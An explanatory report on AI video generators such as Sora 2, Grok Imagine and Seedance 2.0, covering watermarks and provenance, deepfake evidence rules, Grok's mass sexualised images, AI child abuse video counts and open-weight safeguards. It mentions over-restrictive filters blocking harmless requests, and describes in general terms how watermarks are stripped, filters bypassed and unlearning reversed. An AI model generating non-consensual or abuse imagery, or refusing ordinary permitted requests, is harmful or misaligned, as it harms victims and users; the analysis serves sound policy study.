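A visible watermark is the only label that an ordinary viewer can read without a tool, but it is also the easiest to attack. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported that tools for removing Sora's watermark were available within a week of the launch, and that all three that reporters tried worked. Farid called this predictable because the same thing had happened to earlier generators within hours.

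A hidden watermark consists of small changes to the picture or sound that people don't notice but a matching program can detect. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. Such marks are harder to lose by accident, but Wang and colleagues' *RobustSora* cites an earlier benchmark in which every video watermark failed against an attacker with full access to the watermarking system. OpenAI's list of launch safeguards for Sora 2 didn't include a hidden watermark.

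C2PA metadata is a signed record of who made a file and how. The generator's software computes a hash, a short string that changes if the file's contents change, and signs the hash and the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This is the strongest proof of the three, but it is attached to the file and isn't part of the picture, so someone who films their screen gets a new file without it. The signature shows where the file came from but doesn't show that the video is truthful.

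The public needs tools to read these signals. OpenAI has a free online checker that looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks in images and audio, but not video. OpenAI's search tools could trace a video back to Sora, but they were internal. In January 2026, Google told NewsGuard that Gemini's verification covered only content made with Google's own AI.

Social platforms are the other weak point, because they usually convert uploaded videos and can discard the metadata in the process. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and only in the description, where few people would look.

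Farid and Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that easy removal is no reason to give up on watermarks. Tobac called them the "bare minimum" and wanted social media companies to check videos on upload as well. Many of Sora's viral clips still had the logo, which supports keeping watermarks to catch careless people, even though they could do little against someone intent on deceiving.

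### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obvious art, satire and fiction. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. But the disclosure duty doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, which would exempt many of the people who made joke videos with Sora.

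The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market six more months to add the machine-readable marks.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, after legislators postponed it from January. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video and audio file, let users add a visible one, and provide a free public tool for checking whether their system made a file. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data, tell users when they find it, and avoid knowingly removing it. These platform duties address the failure in the Washington Post's test more directly than any duty on developers could.

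These rules came too late to affect Sora much, since only the developer interface was still running by then.

### Video as evidence in court

On 15 October 2026, OpenAI told the US judiciary that there might never be a reliable scientific method for identifying AI-generated video, even if the technology keeps improving, according to *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026) in 台灣大紀元, the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that Meta also warned about the problem.

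The detector tests fit this view but can't prove it. Training pushes a generator's output closer to real footage, so detectors should have less and less to find. But software still found traces in the LTX clips after people no longer could. Nobody knows whether some trace will always remain, so courts can't rely on there being one.

American courts have never required scientific proof that a video is real. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), the side offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what that side claims. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes this as a low standard. Testimony from a witness who recognises the scene may be enough.

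In a recent Iowa case, for example, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it, and the defendant argued that AI could have fabricated it. The woman identified her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction because her testimony was enough to authenticate the video and the defence had offered no evidence of manipulation (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

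Federal judges seem to take a similar view. In a survey of 931 of them, published in March 2026, most indicated that a party could not successfully challenge evidence merely by calling it a deepfake, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. Only 15 had faced such a challenge.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a new Rule 901(c) in case the problem grows, but hasn't approved it. A party who says a video is a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the video is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory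 Committee*.

The symposium was also to cover a draft Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert witnesses when no expert presents it. In May, the committee revised the draft and decided not to recommend action on it yet, according to Furman's (2026) *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The rule could matter for detectors because their scores are machine-generated evidence. Given the test results, a party relying on a detector would have trouble showing that it works on an unfamiliar generator.

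If OpenAI is right, the first step of Rule 901(c) could be hardest for the people who most need the rule. An innocent defendant may have no technical way to show that a very good fake is fake, and would need other evidence, such as an alibi or an inconsistency in the scene. The risk to innocent defendants is greatest when a video arrives anonymously, with no original device and no witness to what it shows. But without the first step, any guilty defendant could force a hearing just by claiming that a video is a deepfake.

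## What has followed where video models had weaker restrictions or none?

The best-documented result of weak restrictions is sexual imagery of real people. Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted an estimated three million sexualised pictures in eleven days. xAI ran the model itself, so it could cut the number sharply within two weeks, though people could still make such pictures in other ways. When ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 with loose limits on film characters and actors' faces, the loudest complaints came from Hollywood, much as they had with Sora. Open-weight video models are the hardest to restrict, because no company can tighten the rules on copies people already have.

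### Grok's pictures

OpenAI banned sexual content from Sora 2 on the first day, but xAI allowed it in Grok Imagine, its generator of images and short videos. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes Grok Imagine as close to unique among the leading hosted video models because xAI deliberately let it make sexual videos.

The material that drew regulators' attention was mostly still pictures. On X, the social network that Musk also controls, users could ask Grok to alter photos that other people had posted of themselves. Three groups counted the resulting images, which Grok's account posted publicly.

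Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined everything Grok's account posted in one 24-hour period in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately conservative estimate that covered only images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

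| What the researchers counted | Period | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures (Oh) | 24 hours | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Sexualised pictures of women (newspaper review) | 9 days | at least 1.8 million | about 8,300 |
| Sexualised pictures of men, women or children (CCDH) | 11 days | about 3.0 million | about 11,400 |

CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled pictures as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The rest is multiplication:

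12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a sample that large, chance could shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. How researchers define "sexualised" matters far more. One might count a picture of somebody in a swimsuit and another might not, which may explain most of the difference between the three rates. The counts also don't show whether the people pictured consented, and some users were presumably altering pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist.

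CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised pictures of children is less certain. It corresponds to only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. It also depends on software judging people's ages. AI Forensics (2026), a research group, used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages in an earlier set of Grok pictures and found that 2 percent showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That category is broader because it includes 18-year-olds and pictures that aren't sexualised.

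Only 6 percent of the pictures in that set showed public figures, so most of the real people affected were probably not famous. They had no agency or union to negotiate with xAI the way Bryan Cranston's did with OpenAI.

### What xAI changed

X limited the editing feature on 9 January and again on 14 January, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The limits clearly had an effect. In the last week of December, about half of the pictures that AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026) sampled from Grok's account showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was under 10 percent. Much of the drop must have come from changes before 14 January.

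AI Forensics wrote that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability", and that people could still get sexualised images of individuals from Grok on 20 January. Engadget also reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people in photos after X had restricted the feature.

This is a weakness of safeguards outside the model. A filter on X covers only requests made through X, and xAI offered the same abilities in an app and on a website.

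### Grok's videos

There is much less evidence on video. Social Media Today (2026) reported that on 2 February, while the investigations were under way, xAI announced Grok Imagine 1.0 and said Imagine had made 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days. That is about 41 million a day, or six times the figure that OpenAI's product lead gave for Sora. xAI did not say what share was sexual or showed real people. CCDH's 65 percent cannot be applied to this total, because CCDH studied still pictures on X during a craze for undressing people.

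AI Forensics, citing Wired, wrote that people had used Grok Imagine outside X to make images and videos "vastly more explicit" than anything Grok's account posted, including full nudity and sexual acts. Months after xAI promised to stop this, Wired reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of celebrities and a politician, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some looked like cartoons and others were photorealistic. The finding doesn't show how common such material is, because public links aren't a random sample of what people make, and private creations may well be worse.

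In November 2025, Grok Imagine did not stand out as a tool for sexual video. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit forums that month, its share of the results in sexual forums was 0.58 times its share in general ones. About a month later, Grok was producing thousands of sexualised pictures an hour. Kamachee and colleagues added this to their revised paper as a warning that hosted models can also be severely misused.

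### What regulators have done

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations within weeks, The New York Times reported. On 26 January, the European Commission opened a formal case against X, which it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it built Grok into the network in the EU, since the law makes X responsible for those preparations as well as for the pictures.

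Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in mid-October. At the same time, it warned X separately about the removal of illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Nine months is much longer than the eleven days in which Grok made three million pictures. The investigations may change how companies prepare their next release, but they could do little for people whose pictures were already circulating.

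### Seedance 2.0 and Hollywood

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and within days users were sharing realistic clips of film stars and studio characters. One of the most widely shared showed Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting. Disney and the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters, and ByteDance replied that it would strengthen its safeguards.

The episode resembles Sora's first week, except that the association had only issued a public statement against OpenAI. The studios may have thought they could bargain with OpenAI, which had quickly promised owners more control. They may also have lost patience when a second developer made the same choice four months after the first.

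By October, ByteDance's restrictions seem to have been strict enough to lose Seedance 2.5 points on the SuperCLUE benchmark. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, other kinds of harmful request still often worked on Seedance 2.0. Those tests covered violence, sexual content, crime, hate and politics, but not copyright, so they can't show whether ByteDance fixed what the studios complained about.

In both cases, loose copyright rules mainly harmed owners who could afford lawyers, and the developer could respond by changing its filters. The harm from sexual deepfakes and open-weight models doesn't fall mainly on people who can afford lawyers, and the developer of an open-weight model can't respond by changing its filters.

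### Ten open-weight model families

Kamachee and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out which open video models people use for sexual content. They started with every general-purpose video model from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 downloads in a month on a large model-sharing site, as of 8 October 2025. They then grouped versions and adaptations by developer into ten families, including Alibaba's Wan 2.x, Tencent's HunyuanVideo and Nvidia's Cosmos.

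They then looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which offered no way to count anything. They chose six Reddit forums (three general, three sexual), a site where people share adapted models, and an archive of that site. For each family, they counted search results and divided the family's share of the sexual results by its share of the rest. A ratio above 1 means the family was more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere.

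| Family | Reddit results | Adapted models | Videos on the model-sharing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% of sexual, 16% of other (ratio 2.54) | 62% and 41% (1.50) | 94% and 91% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% and 24% (1.90) | 8% and 9% (0.89) | not available |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% and 9% (0.70) | 16% and 24% (0.67) | 5% and 3% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% and 11% (0.04) | 6% and 3% (2.33) | 1% and 6% (0.17) |
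| Other six families | 8% and 41% | 9% and 24% | under 0.1% of each |

These four families accounted for more than 90 percent of the sexual results in every search. Wan alone accounted for most of the adapted models and nearly all of the videos.

The paper goes further and says all four models are used disproportionately for sexual content, but its figures support this only for Wan. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each exceeded a ratio of 1 in only one of three searches. The last column calls for caution even with Wan, which made 94 percent of the sexual videos on the site but also 91 percent of the others, so its dominance there mostly reflects its overall popularity. Search counts are also imprecise, since a term as short as "Wan" can match posts about something else.

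A larger problem is that the study used all sexual content as a proxy for abuse. It was meant to be about non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of a real person, real or generated, that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent. Kamachee and colleagues did not search for this imagery because doing so would have been legally and ethically risky and because people mostly trade it out of sight. They assumed that a model popular for sexual content would also be popular for non-consensual imagery.

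The researchers acknowledge as a flaw that some AI pornography is in a cartoon style and shows nobody real, though they did not notice any of the ten model families being used mainly for that. But photorealistic videos can also show invented adults, or real ones who agreed. A family could therefore have a high share of sexual content and a low share of abuse, or the reverse, and these searches would not show it. The study is good evidence about which models matter for sexual video in general, but it does not estimate how many people were victims.

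### The precedent of 2022

Kamachee and colleagues argue that video generation is following the same course as image generation did in 2022. In April 2022, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 as a hosted model. The company had filtered sexual material out of the training data, and it also filtered prompts and images. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people.

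Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. The model's training data came from the web and included pornography and some child abuse material. Users could turn off its filter for sexual images, and other people built software that made the model easier to use and personalise. At first the fakes were mostly of celebrities, but soon anyone with photos online could become a target. In the United States, reports of child exploitation involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, though these also cover non-image material such as AI-written guides to grooming.

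DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in too many ways to isolate one cause. A better comparison is between Stability AI's own releases, because the company filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2 in November 2022. Users complained, and it seems to have gone back to less filtered data for the next model, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the adapted versions of each that people had shared:

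| Version | Training data | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual models for each non-sexual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Most of the fall from 37,075 sexual models to 186 reflects version 2's unpopularity for every purpose, rather than its filtering. The number of non-sexual models also fell, by a factor of about 80, from about 75,700 for version 1 to 930 for version 2. These figures come from dividing the number of sexual models by the ratio in the last column.

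Filtering may have caused some of that unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual content, though others also complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. If people did leave because of the filter, it worked, but a company competing for users may not want to lose them.

### How many abuse videos are there?

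The most alarming figure on AI video comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online. According to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024:

(3,440 − 13) / 13 ≈ 263.6, or a rise of 26,362%

The calculation is correct, but the percentage is so large mainly because analysts found only 13 videos in 2024. Each additional video found in 2025 adds almost eight percentage points. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) revised the 2025 count from 3,440 to 3,443, which raised the increase to 26,385 percent. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024, the increase would have been about half as large, even with the same number of videos in 2025.

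Growth was still very fast between the two halves of 2025, a comparison that avoids measuring from a tiny base. The IWF (2025) found 1,286 such videos in the first half, which leaves about 2,150 for the second, an increase of two-thirds.

The 3,443 AI videos were about one in twenty of the 63,682 criminal videos of all kinds counted in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. AI images and videos together rose only 14 percent in 2025, to 8,029, according to the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, and a substantial fall in still images in 2025 as videos increased.

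The fall did not last. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that analysts found 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Swings like these are a reason to treat the counts as a record of what analysts came across, which depends on where they look and what people report.

The counts may also be too low. Analysts label material as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is fake, or if its maker left information about how they made it, according to Euronews (2026). They would count a convincing video with none of these signs as footage of real abuse. The IWF writes that its experts can sometimes recognise a fake only because they know the child and know that the event never happened.

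The IWF placed 65 percent of the AI videos in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos. Many of the AI videos show real, recognisable children, including past victims of abuse.

Children are also reporting fakes of themselves. A British service that helps under-18s remove sexual images had already received 420 reports in 2026 about pictures that the child believed somebody had faked or altered, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). These reports include still pictures and probably miss most cases.

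The rise in videos coincided with rapid improvement in open-weight video models, and IWF analysts believe better tools have attracted more offenders. The counts alone don't show which models made the videos.

### Can a developer protect an open-weight model?

Users can remove any filter that comes with a downloaded model, so the defences worth discussing change the model itself or make harmful versions harder to find.

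The first safeguard is filtering the training data. To get sexual images from a filtered model, someone has to collect material and train the model further, which takes skill and effort, but others can then use the result. Filtering can also fail from the start. Alibaba's technical report on Wan 2.1 has one sentence about removing sexual material from the training data, yet Wan became the leading family of models for sexual video. Alibaba did not answer researchers' questions about how the filter worked.

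A developer can also train a finished model to lose an ability, which researchers call unlearning. With most methods, careful prompts or a little further training can bring the ability back. Newer methods try to make the change last. One that Kamachee and colleagues cite withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images, where a step is one small update to the model's weights, and the model could still learn from harmless pictures. However, a user could train the model for more than 2,500 steps. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on image models, so it's uncertain how well they would hold up in a large video model.

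Open-weight models also need different testing from hosted ones. It makes sense to test a hosted model by entering bad requests and seeing what it produces, as OpenAI did with Sora 2. With an open-weight model, testers should also try retraining it to produce harmful output, because users will. A company can first offer the model as a hosted service, watch how people misuse it, and fix what it can before publishing the weights, since it can't fix the released model afterward.

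Hardly any developers report doing these things. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten model families they studied and wrote to all ten developers, but only one replied.

| Measure | Developers that mentioned it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 2 |
| Training the finished model against sexual content | 0 |
| Testing whether it can make sexual content | 2 |
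| Testing it after harmful retraining | 0 |
| Releasing it in stages | 0 |
| Banning intimate imagery in the licence | 5 |

A licence is the most common measure and also the weakest, because it can't stop a person the developer will never identify. Some developers may have taken precautions they didn't report, but buyers and regulators can't give them credit for those. Several of the companies aren't based in English-speaking countries, and the researchers read only English reports, so they may have missed precautions described in other languages.

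Sites that host AI models can also restrict them. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new laws, the leading site for models that generate sexual content banned those built to imitate real people. 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the trade in non-consensual pornography. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to another large site, which had rules against them but left some up for nearly five months. When one site bans models, part of the problem moves elsewhere, so bans work much better if other sites act at the same time.

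Kamachee and colleagues think these measures are worth taking even though capable, poorly protected models are already in circulation. They draw a comparison with online piracy. Search engines can't make pirated films disappear, but one review found that removing links to them raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, because casual users gave up. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so requiring extra effort should deter many of them.

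The analogy has limits, because a studio gains whenever some pirates become customers, but safeguards that deter only lazy people don't help a woman with one determined stalker. Safeguards also protect less if one developer's caution just sends users to a rival's model, as may have happened with Stable Diffusion 2. Still, people moved to Wan because it was better, and they will presumably move on from Wan too, so the safeguards in the next popular model will matter even though the old files remain available.

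### The case for releasing weights

Kamachee and colleagues don't conclude that companies should keep every video model closed. Open weights spread control over an important technology beyond a few firms, and they let outside researchers study how a model works. Shykula and colleagues, for example, improved a deepfake detector by retraining it on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5.

Open-weight models also give users independence. When OpenAI shut down Sora 2, everyone who had built a product or workflow around it had to find a replacement. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it as long as their computer works, can keep their scripts and pictures private, and doesn't have to deal with an over-cautious filter like the one that blocked videos of robots having kitchen accidents.

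Video models also have legitimate sexual uses. Adults can consent to generated images of themselves or make erotic films with invented characters, and in some countries the law protects this as expression. No filter on the model can perfectly separate depictions of consenting adults from depictions of people who never agreed, because the model needs much the same abilities to generate both.

Much of this argument is about open weights in general, and a developer could accept it while still filtering the training data and testing the model properly. The case for restriction is strongest for sexual material involving children, which has no legitimate use to weigh against the harm. The general benefits of openness don't depend on the model being able to produce it.

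### What the law requires

American federal law concentrates on distribution. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' material must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act puts no duty on the company whose model made the image.

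Some states have gone further. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator if someone used it to make deepfakes and the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. It is unclear how a court would apply "reasonable" to a model that other people have modified.

US prosecutors can charge people who produce AI child abuse images that depict a real child, and they can use obscenity law when no real child is involved. But when the IWF reviewed the law in March 2026, no federal statute specifically banned models built to make such material. A federal trial court had also ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated images, though not their production.

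In the UK, making, possessing or sharing child sexual abuse imagery is illegal however it was made. The country has also banned adapting AI models to produce such imagery and distributing those models, with up to five years in prison for developing one, InternetUA reported in October 2026. In January, after the Grok scandal, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she had accelerated a ban on using AI to create non-consensual intimate images of adults, which would apply even if the maker never shared them.

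In Britain, a company that tests whether its model can produce child abuse imagery risks committing a crime if the model does so. The government therefore proposed a legal defence that would let developers and approved bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation run these tests before a release.

Platforms have their own duties under British law. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

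In the EU, Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. A proposed directive on child sexual abuse would ban creating, adapting, possessing or distributing models designed to make abuse imagery. EU legislators were still negotiating it in March 2026.

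The bans on models depend on what a model was designed or adapted to do. They cover a version that an offender has trained for abuse, but probably not the general-purpose model it came from, whose developer can say it was meant for making films.

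## Was OpenAI right to release Sora 2 as it did?

OpenAI had good reasons to let people use Sora 2 before it had worked out every rule, but they don't justify its initial rules. The company knew about most of the serious harms before the launch, and it could have avoided some of them without giving up much by asking permission first.

### The case for learning in public

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a new product, that rules written in advance block harmless uses, that the public needs time to adapt, and that competitors will release similar models anyway.

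Some uses did surprise OpenAI. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast interview from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Altman said people were making memes of themselves and their friends for group chats, which OpenAI hadn't planned for. Field's (2025) *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* reports that Altman had expected people either to open their cameos to everyone or to keep them closed, but that many wanted to open them with conditions. A test among OpenAI's staff could easily have missed this, since colleagues have reasons to be somewhat careful with each other's faces.

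But OpenAI knew about the most serious misuses when it released Sora 2. On launch day, it listed the non-consensual use of people's likenesses and misleading videos as risks. In his launch post, *Sora 2*, Altman wrote that he could imagine "many ways it could be used for bullying". Some employees who saw the app in late September also worried about its safety, even with guardrails, according to *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal report by Jin and Toonkel (2026). OpenAI had also shown that it could wait. CyberScoop reported that the company held back the first Sora until after the 2024 US election because of fears about disinformation.

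How fast it reacted after the launch depended on the problem:

| Problem | Did OpenAI expect it? | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Yes, it had prepared an opt-out form | Promised a change after 3 days and was blocking them after about a week |
| Cameos made to say offensive things | Altman said it surprised him | Let people write instructions for their cameos after 5 days |
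| Demeaning videos of the dead | Probably, since it had exempted them from its ban | Paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after about two weeks, but not of many others |
| Living celebrities without a cameo | Yes, it had named the risk | Announced better safeguards after 20 days |
| False news videos | Yes, it had named the risk | Blocked some workarounds but relied mainly on labels and later enforcement |

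OpenAI deserves some credit for responding within a week, which is fast for a large company. But the quickest changes were to rules and settings, which it could change whenever it wanted. In the table, complaints appear to have worked best when they came from studios, celebrities and famous families. The changes applied to new videos, and OpenAI could not retrieve the old ones from TikTok or people's phones.

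Sora's filters did block a lot of innocent requests, and Altman told reporters in the first week that users were calling it "way too restrictive". But starting too strictly is easier to correct than starting too loosely. Someone who wants to make a SpongeBob video may have to wait a month, while a racist video of somebody's father may circulate for years. Altman said that OpenAI was starting conservatively and would "find ways to allow more over time". That is the sensible order, but with fictional characters and dead public figures, OpenAI started loosely and added restrictions later.

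The best reply is that strict rules tend to stay in place because, as Joanne Jang has pointed out, staff can't picture everything a ban prevents. But OpenAI could have dealt with that by setting a date to review each rule.

Altman's more interesting argument is that the release helps people adapt to AI video. He told reporters that people ignore what OpenAI says about a technology until the company releases it. He wanted to use "this window", before video models without safeguards became common, to show everyone what was coming. In the a16z interview, he compared this to ChatGPT, which made many people take AI seriously for the first time. He is probably right that a release gets more attention, since a free app at the top of the App Store reaches people who would never read a safety report.

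It's less clear that the attention made people better at dealing with fakes. They still misjudged many clips after the launch, and in experiments even explicit warnings only partly worked. Without a before-and-after test, we can only guess how much the attention helped.

Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, quotes a much darker view from Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI. He said OpenAI had "normalized" a world in which people can't be sure what they see in their feeds, whether it is comedy or war footage. He has no before-and-after measurement either. He and Altman may be describing the same change, since people who know any video might be fake are harder to fool and also harder to convince with a real one.

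Altman's prediction about competitors was correct. Grok Imagine and Seedance 2.0 soon caused scandals of their own, and within a year anyone could download a model that voters preferred to Sora 2 Pro. This is a reason to release a video generator at some point, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to let people use characters without permission.

This argument is also in tension with the one about adaptation. Altman told reporters that OpenAI would not have "the only good video model" for much longer. But Google's Veo 3 had been making realistic talking videos since May, so the public had already had some of the warning Altman wanted to give. If OpenAI really had been the only company with a good model, it would have had time for a few more weeks of testing.

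### The demand for withdrawal

The most forceful opposition came from the consumer group Public Citizen. In its letter to Altman dated 10 November, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), J.B. Branch asked OpenAI to remove the model from its apps, its website and the developer service it offered through Microsoft's Azure. He wanted it suspended indefinitely while OpenAI worked out firm limits with lawyers, civil rights organisations and democracy advocates. He sent copies to congressional oversight committees and the Federal Trade Commission.

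Branch relied mainly on press reports. One of the worst problems he listed was fetish content. Citing Business Insider, he wrote that users were putting real women who had opted into the cameo feature into clothed fetish videos about pregnancy, "inflation" and giantesses. Other videos showed young men, possibly minors, with a porn star. A nudity filter would miss such clips, so preventing them required a different safeguard from the ones OpenAI had tested most thoroughly.

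Branch accused OpenAI of asking forgiveness instead of permission. This is the critics' strongest argument, because many of the people harmed had never agreed to take part. Someone who installs a new app and records a cameo accepts some risk, but Robin Williams' daughter, the woman whose stalker used Sora, and the people who saw a fake confession of benefit fraud on TikTok did not. Complaints from outsiders like these were also one of the main ways OpenAI learned what was wrong. AP (2026) reported that the company cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from families and the actors' union. Relying on complaints works badly for victims who have no union and don't know that a video of them exists.

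The critics are also right that a viral app is a poor way to run a limited trial. Sora was open by invitation in two countries, yet it had a million downloads within five days. "We thought we could slow down the ramp; that didn't happen," Altman told reporters, although OpenAI ran the invitation system itself. OpenAI then opened the developer interface six days after the launch, while it was still fixing the copyright rules, though the interface soon had strict filters on characters and faces.

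Limiting Sora 2 to a much smaller group of users would not have kept its effects small, because people without an invitation could still watch copies of the videos. The pepper-spray clip went viral on Instagram while OpenAI was still admitting people by invitation.

Branch overstated other parts of his case. He wrote that Sora's safeguards were "non-existent in practice", although Sora had refused more hateful prompts than any other generator in the ADL's test. He called the provenance signals useless because people could remove the watermark in minutes, but many viral clips still had it, and fact-checkers relied on it. He also wanted a process that "provides guarantees against the profound social risks before any public release". No testing can provide such guarantees, so taken literally, his standard would prevent the release of any video generator.

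Branch's timing weakened his case further, because by 10 November OpenAI had already changed its rules on characters, cameos and King. The remaining problems, mainly harassment and false news, were serious, but an indefinite shutdown would also have taken the app away from many people making harmless videos, which Branch conceded had "some social utility". A pause of a few weeks in early October, while OpenAI fixed the problems it already knew about, would have been much easier to defend, but OpenAI neither paused the app nor shut it down.

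### What OpenAI could have done instead

There were many possible launches between the one OpenAI chose and no launch at all.

The least disruptive alternative was to require opt-in from rights holders for characters, and from families for people who had died recently enough to have close relatives. This would have prevented most of the copyright dispute and most of the videos that distressed the Williams and Carlin families. OpenAI could have done it, because it moved to something like opt-in for characters within about a week. Users would have lost some good parodies, and the app might have had a duller first week. For historical figures such as Lincoln, the rule would have done more harm and much less good, so it would have needed a time limit. Opt-in would not have reduced hoaxes that used invented people.

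OpenAI could also have delayed more of its riskiest features, as it did with video uploads and photos of people. The setting that opened a cameo to everyone was the obvious one to hold back. If OpenAI had limited cameos to people the owner approved until strict mode was ready, the stranger who targeted the YouTuber Justine Ezarik could not have used her cameo, and neither could most of the people making fetish videos. The app would have had less publicity, since Jake Paul's cameo brought it a lot of attention, and friends could still have misused each other's faces.

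More outside testing before the launch would have helped most with weak enforcement. A few independent teams with a month of access would probably have found the weaknesses that Reality Defender and NewsGuard exposed soon after the release. But the teams could not have predicted how a craze would spread through a feed, and the testing would have delayed the launch.

Outside testers can also cause trouble. In November 2024, artists who had been testing the first Sora as volunteers publicly shared access to it to protest what they considered exploitation, according to *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024). Paying testers properly is one possible remedy. OpenAI can also cut off leaked access to a hosted model, so the leak is a weak argument for testing only in-house.

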